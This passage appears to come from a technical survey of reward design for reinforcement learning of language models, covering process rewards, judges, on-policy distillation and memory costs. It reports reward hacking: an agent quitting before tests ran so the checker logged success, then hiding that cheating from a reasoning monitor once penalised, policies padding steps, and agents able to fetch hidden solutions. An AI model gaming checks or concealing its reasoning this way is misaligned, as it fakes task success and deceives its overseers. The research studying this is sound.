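A program that checks answers does not reward style, but it may have loopholes. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a coding agent that learned to quit before the tests had run, which the checker recorded as success. A second model that read the agent's written reasoning caught many such cases. When the researchers also penalised the agent for reasoning that revealed cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

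Adding components to a composite reward limits how much reward any one exploit can add, but gives the policy more components to exploit. Optimisation usually exploits the easiest one, such as the length reward in the mathematics experiment, where a threshold worked better than a lower weight. Rubrics have a similar weakness. Suppose a medical checklist gives points for mentioning each of three warning signs and has no item for false statements. A policy can get full marks by listing warning signs indiscriminately. Deducting points for irrelevant or false claims would close this gap, provided the judge can recognise them.

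Rewarding single steps can also fail in a way seen in older work. Ng and colleagues describe how a simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving towards a goal and not penalised for moving away, learned to ride in circles. A policy that writes text can similarly add steps that each bring a little reward. Suppose a process reward model gives the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The policy could pad the solution with three trivial steps that each score 1.0, or leave out the weak step.

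| How step scores combine | Original | Three trivial steps added | Weak step left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding most. Taking the minimum does not reward padding, but it does reward skipping a difficult step, so it still needs a check on the final answer.

Training runs have confirmed the danger. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that policies earned high process rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and some ended up worse than policies trained only on whether the final answer was right. Capping the reward for each step helped, as did rewarding the difference between neighbouring steps, which keeps the total from growing with the number of steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaced the sum of future step rewards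 with their minimum. Training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while the minimum matched the results of training on checked answers with 30% as many training steps. The best model was also trained on checked final answers for a tenth of the problems.

Methods that split up a fixed total, such as RED, don't have this weakness, because padding adds no reward unless it raises the final score. But they inherit every error in that score, and may lead the policy to exploit those errors sooner, as when RED with RLOO made responses more helpful but less safe. The fine-grained rewards of Wu and colleagues avoided the irrelevant passages that preference training had encouraged. Finer signals have thus been easier to exploit when they add up without limit, but harder when they detect a fault that the overall score misses. Gao, Coste, Eisenstein and Aouad and their colleagues all optimised scores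 for whole responses, so no over-optimisation curves yet compare a token-level reward with a terminal reward from the same labels.

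## Published training recipes: which components are used and what they cost to run

Developers who published their reward designs in 2025 and 2026 mostly gave each response a single score. A program scored the response if it could check the answer, and a language-model judge scored it otherwise. Several developers then trained the final model on a per-token signal taken from the probabilities of specialised models rather than from token-level labels. At 8 billion parameters, each frozen scorer adds about 16 GB of memory, compared with 128 GB for PPO's value model. Judges that write text also add time, but not much when the responses are long.

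Developers' reports show what works at a scale few academic experiments reach, but they seldom show which component produced the gains. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets and so show only the mixture's combined effect. That study trained a model on five datasets one at a time and gave a 95% interval for every gain. Testing reward components the same way would mean repeating an expensive run with one component removed. Companies also choose what to disclose, so when a report leaves out a component, the developers may have tried it without success or may be keeping it secret.

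### From one reward model to checking programs

InstructGPT used a single reward model for all requests. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained two, because helpfulness and safety can conflict. The policy received the safety score if the request was likely to draw an unsafe answer or if that score fell below 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. For GPT-4, OpenAI added rule-based graders, GPT-4 models that classified each response using a written rubric. These graders rewarded the policy for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

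DeepSeek relied more on programs. Its experimental model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), learned from two checks: whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit a learned process reward model, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding searches.

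DeepSeek's first two objections concern step labels, so they matter less for models such as TCRM, which learn from judgements of whole responses. The third, that the policy can learn to exploit the reward model, applies to any learned reward. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used preference reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the policy began to exploit them when training went on longer. *Stop Summation* later attributed part of the trouble with process rewards to adding up the step scores, which DeepSeek had not mentioned in its objections.

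### Four recipes from 2025 and 2026

Four later reports describe their rewards in more detail: *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI; *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi; *DeepSeek-V4* (2026); and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

| Model | Tasks a program can check | Other tasks | How the signals combine | Signal finer than the response |
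|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Reference answers, tests, constraints | Judge's score from 0 to 1 | One scorer per request | None |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Programs with a judge, unit tests | Judge with rubrics and reference answers | Teacher signal plus weighted outcome advantage | Teacher's probability for each token |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | The policy itself, judging with rubrics | Separate specialists, merged by distillation | Teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
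| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Programs, hidden tests | Judge that compares two responses | Joint training, then specialists merged by distillation | Teacher's probability for each token, penalties on malformed tokens |

Olmo 3 has the simplest design. Each request went to the scorer for its domain, so there were no weights to choose for combining scores. Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 requests, with roughly 30,000 each for mathematics and instruction following and somewhat over 20,000 each for programming and chat. In instruction following, a response earned 1 only if it met every constraint. For chat, the language model Qwen3 32B scored each response between 0 and 1, comparing it with a reference answer where one existed.

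Every token in an Olmo response receives the same advantage, which is the response's score minus the group's mean score. The developers call their loss "token-level" only because they average it over all tokens in the batch, so that each token counts equally in long and short responses.

The developers also dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model and report that this did not cause over-optimisation. Mixing the domains probably helped. When they trained only on instruction following, the score on one instruction-following test rose but the AlpacaEval score fell, whereas both held up with the full mixture. Even with the mixture, however, extending the 32-billion-parameter model's training from 750 to 2,300 steps raised its score on a harder instruction-following test from 47.6 to 68.1 but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1.

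Olmo 3 also shows that response-level labels can be cheap, since its developers needed no person or judge to compare responses. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model with DPO on 200,000 pairs in which the preferred response always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter version, this training raised the average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while imitating the preferred responses alone lowered it to 64.5. For images, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) labels responses by whether their final result is correct, then combines the DPO loss with a second loss that uses right-or-wrong labels.

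### Judges and penalties in the larger recipes

Xiaomi chose its scoring method to suit the task. It trained its coding agents on more than 100,000 tasks scored by unit tests. For web pages, a model scored appearance and function together from video recordings of the page in use, because screenshots led to more mistakes.

In DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself replaces a conventional reward model. It uses rubrics to judge responses to tasks that programs can't check, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs few human annotations, but its description of the method includes no figures for a separate judge. If the model has learned something false, it may write it in a response and then accept it when judging.

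NVIDIA found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models. Judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain", so NVIDIA built its judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. The judge reads two responses, scores each and ranks them. When given several principles, it does this for each principle and then overall. Only the overall scores are used as rewards.

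NVIDIA trained its software engineering teacher with a binary reward from hidden tests at the end of each task. That reward can reinforce faulty steps taken along the way, so NVIDIA adds one finer signal, a negative advantage on the tokens in malformed reasoning or a malformed tool call. This takes little extra work because the fault's position is known.

Tests also need safeguards against cheating. A software agent could find the official solution in later commits to the code it was repairing, so NVIDIA deleted those commits and blocked commands that might download them.

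### How on-policy distillation works

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (December 2025) reported that training on all kinds of tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages. Six months later, NVIDIA had found that as the number of tasks grew, each contributed only a few examples to a batch, which diluted its signal. It therefore trained more than ten specialist models and merged their skills into one model with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek also replaced its mixed reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, traces the version with several teachers to MiMo-V2-Flash and lists OpenAI's latest GPT models among its users.

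The model in training is the student, and each specialist is a teacher.

1. The student writes a response.
2. The teacher for that kind of request reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The student raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others.

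In symbols:

advantage(t) = ln π_teacher(t) − ln π(t)

loss = average, over the student's responses, of the sum over tokens of [ln π(t) − ln π_teacher(t)]

The loss is a KL divergence that trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital is" the student gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" probabilities of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. "Canberra" then receives ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 and "Sydney" receives ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. If the two models agree on the probability of each earlier word, those words receive zero, so the signal falls only on the city name. Computing it doesn't require a value model or a group of responses to compare.

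In practice, each token is credited only with its own log-ratio. If a token leads the student into text where the student later does badly, the later tokens are penalized for it.

The change to existing software is small. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes it as replacing one line of GRPO, the one that computes the advantage. Xiaomi keeps the outcome reward as well:

advantage(t) = ln π_teacher(t) − ln π(t) + α × outcome advantage of the response

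With this addition, the student can learn to outperform its teacher where a checker confirms the improvement. In the later MiMo-V2.5, a frozen copy of the student can also act as a teacher, which limits the student's drift on requests where the specialists would lead it to produce unfamiliar text.

### How it differs from a learned reward

Distillation has a fixed target, since every advantage is zero once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. This rules out the usual kind of over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising a learned reward. However, the student also picks up any exploits the teacher model learned, so if the teacher pads its mathematics solutions, the student will learn to do the same.

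The signal also measures resemblance and not merit. A correct sentence that the teacher would rarely write gets a negative advantage.

DPO's implicit token reward is also a log-ratio, but its denominator is the probability under a frozen reference model, so the reward doesn't shrink as the policy improves. Chen and colleagues, who distil an over-trained copy of a policy (the teacher) back into the original (the student), compared a fixed denominator with the student's current probability. With the fixed denominator, the student was more likely to surpass its teacher and moved further from its starting point.

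Distillation turns what a teacher model has learned into a token-level signal, without anyone labelling tokens. Most of the teachers learned from tests, reference answers and judges of whole responses, and others imitated stronger models. The student needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, which in practice means that both models must tokenize text the same way. The teacher must also be better than the student at the task and able to interpret the student's writing.

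### What distillation recovers

The table gives scores before and after distillation. SWE-Bench Verified covers repairs to real software, Terminal Bench covers command-line work, BrowseComp covers web research, and Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions from many fields.

| Model | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
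| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp | 42.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 86.2 | 90.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

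Xiaomi's results include two clear exceptions to its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap to the teacher. In creative writing, where the teacher was an earlier version of the student, the student lost almost four points.

NVIDIA's explanation for its own weak results may also apply to Xiaomi's BrowseComp score. The teacher scores only text that the student writes. If the teacher learned to reason from different examples than the student did, that text differs from what the teacher was trained on, and the teacher's probabilities become unreliable. Xiaomi's BrowseComp teacher was trained by imitation, while its mathematics and software teachers were trained by reinforcement learning.

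NVIDIA tested a remedy, a short "warm-up" in which the student first imitates some of the teacher's training examples. The warm-up raised distillation's score from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp and from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPval, a test of office work. On Humanity's Last Exam it added only 0.4 points, probably because the teacher had gained abilities from further training that the student's attempts rarely used. Distillation therefore works best when the student can already produce good responses and needs to do so more often.

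Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's prediction to use. The formula above uses only the token the student chose. DeepSeek found that this makes the gradient noisy and training often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. NVIDIA also tried using the full vocabulary, but it did consistently worse than the single-token method on some agent tests, including Terminal Bench. NVIDIA suspects that the teacher's full prediction is unreliable after text the teacher would not have written. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, matches the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. These reports don't settle which method is best, because their models, teachers and data all differ. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the open question of how to weight teachers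 whose habits conflict.

### A memory budget for 8-billion-parameter models

The table assumes that every model has 8 billion parameters. A frozen model needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 GB. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB. Of those 16 bytes, 2 hold the weight, 2 hold its gradient, and 12 hold a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimiser keeps.

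| Set-up | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 GB |
| PRIME, with a reward model updated during training | Policy, reward model | Reference model | 272 GB |
| GRPO with an ensemble of five | Policy | Reference model, five reward models | 224 GB |
| GRPO with one reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 GB |
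| Distillation, one teacher loaded at a time | Policy | Teacher | 144 GB |
| GRPO with checking programs and no drift penalty | Policy | None | 128 GB |

Dropping the value model saves 128 GB of memory, enough for eight frozen scorers. PPO can also run in 160 GB if one frozen model serves as both reward model and value model. PRIME's token rewards need almost as much memory as PPO because the reward model must keep being trained.

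These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results that training stores) and the extra copies of the policy that write responses. Scorers can also be larger than the policy. The 32-billion-parameter judge in the Olmo 3 recipe would take 64 GB.

Keeping ten teachers loaded would bring distillation's memory use to 288 GB, the same as PPO's. DeepSeek instead stores its teachers centrally and loads each one when needed. Storing a teacher's predictions over the whole vocabulary would also take 2 GB for a 10,000-token response, with 100,000 possible tokens at 2 bytes each. DeepSeek saves only the teacher's last internal representation at each position and recomputes the predictions during training. If that representation has 8,192 numbers, an assumed but typical size, the same response takes about 0.16 GB.

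### What the scorers cost in time

The compute needed for training signals now matters more. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

Most of the training time goes into generating responses. In a representative Olmo 3 run, each training step lasted 1,000 seconds, of which updating the model took 125. The 32-billion-parameter version used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train. Generation and training overlap, so adding the value model that PPO requires would not have lengthened the step, even if it doubled the training work to 250 seconds, provided it fitted in memory. In such a system, memory use is a stronger argument against PPO than training time.

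Unlike an ordinary reward model, a judge that writes text generates it one token at a time, as the policy does. The Olmo judge could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the policy's responses averaged 14,628, so judging a chat response added at most 14% to the number of tokens generated. Chat made up a fifth of the requests, so if chat responses were as long as the others, judging added at most about 3% overall. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, each judge token takes roughly 4.6 times as much computation as a policy token, so the added computation is closer to 13%.

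When responses are short, however, judging them can take more tokens than generating them. A 2,048-token judgement is almost seven times as long as a 300-token reply. Pairwise judging can take even more, because comparing all 16 responses in a group with one another requires 120 judgements, although comparing each response only with the next requires 16.

A smaller judge may be enough. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested judges at different prices on tasks that programs can only partly check. Two inexpensive open models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, produced some of the best policies. Very weak judges could harm training, but the judge with the highest agreement was not always the best choice, as is also the case with ordinary reward models.

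Programs that check responses use no GPU memory, but they need their own infrastructure. Xiaomi ran more than 10,000 software containers at once for its coding tasks, and its automatic set-up worked for only 70% of the environments it attempted. At NVIDIA, the isolated environments and tools that agents use caused 36% of the software failures during reinforcement learning.

Distillation saves time on generating responses, the slowest step. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning needed 16 responses to each request, while its distillation needed one, and generating more brought no benefit. For the same number of requests and responses of equal length, the student therefore generates a sixteenth as much text. But NVIDIA also had to train more than ten teachers, most of which needed reinforcement learning or extra imitation training.
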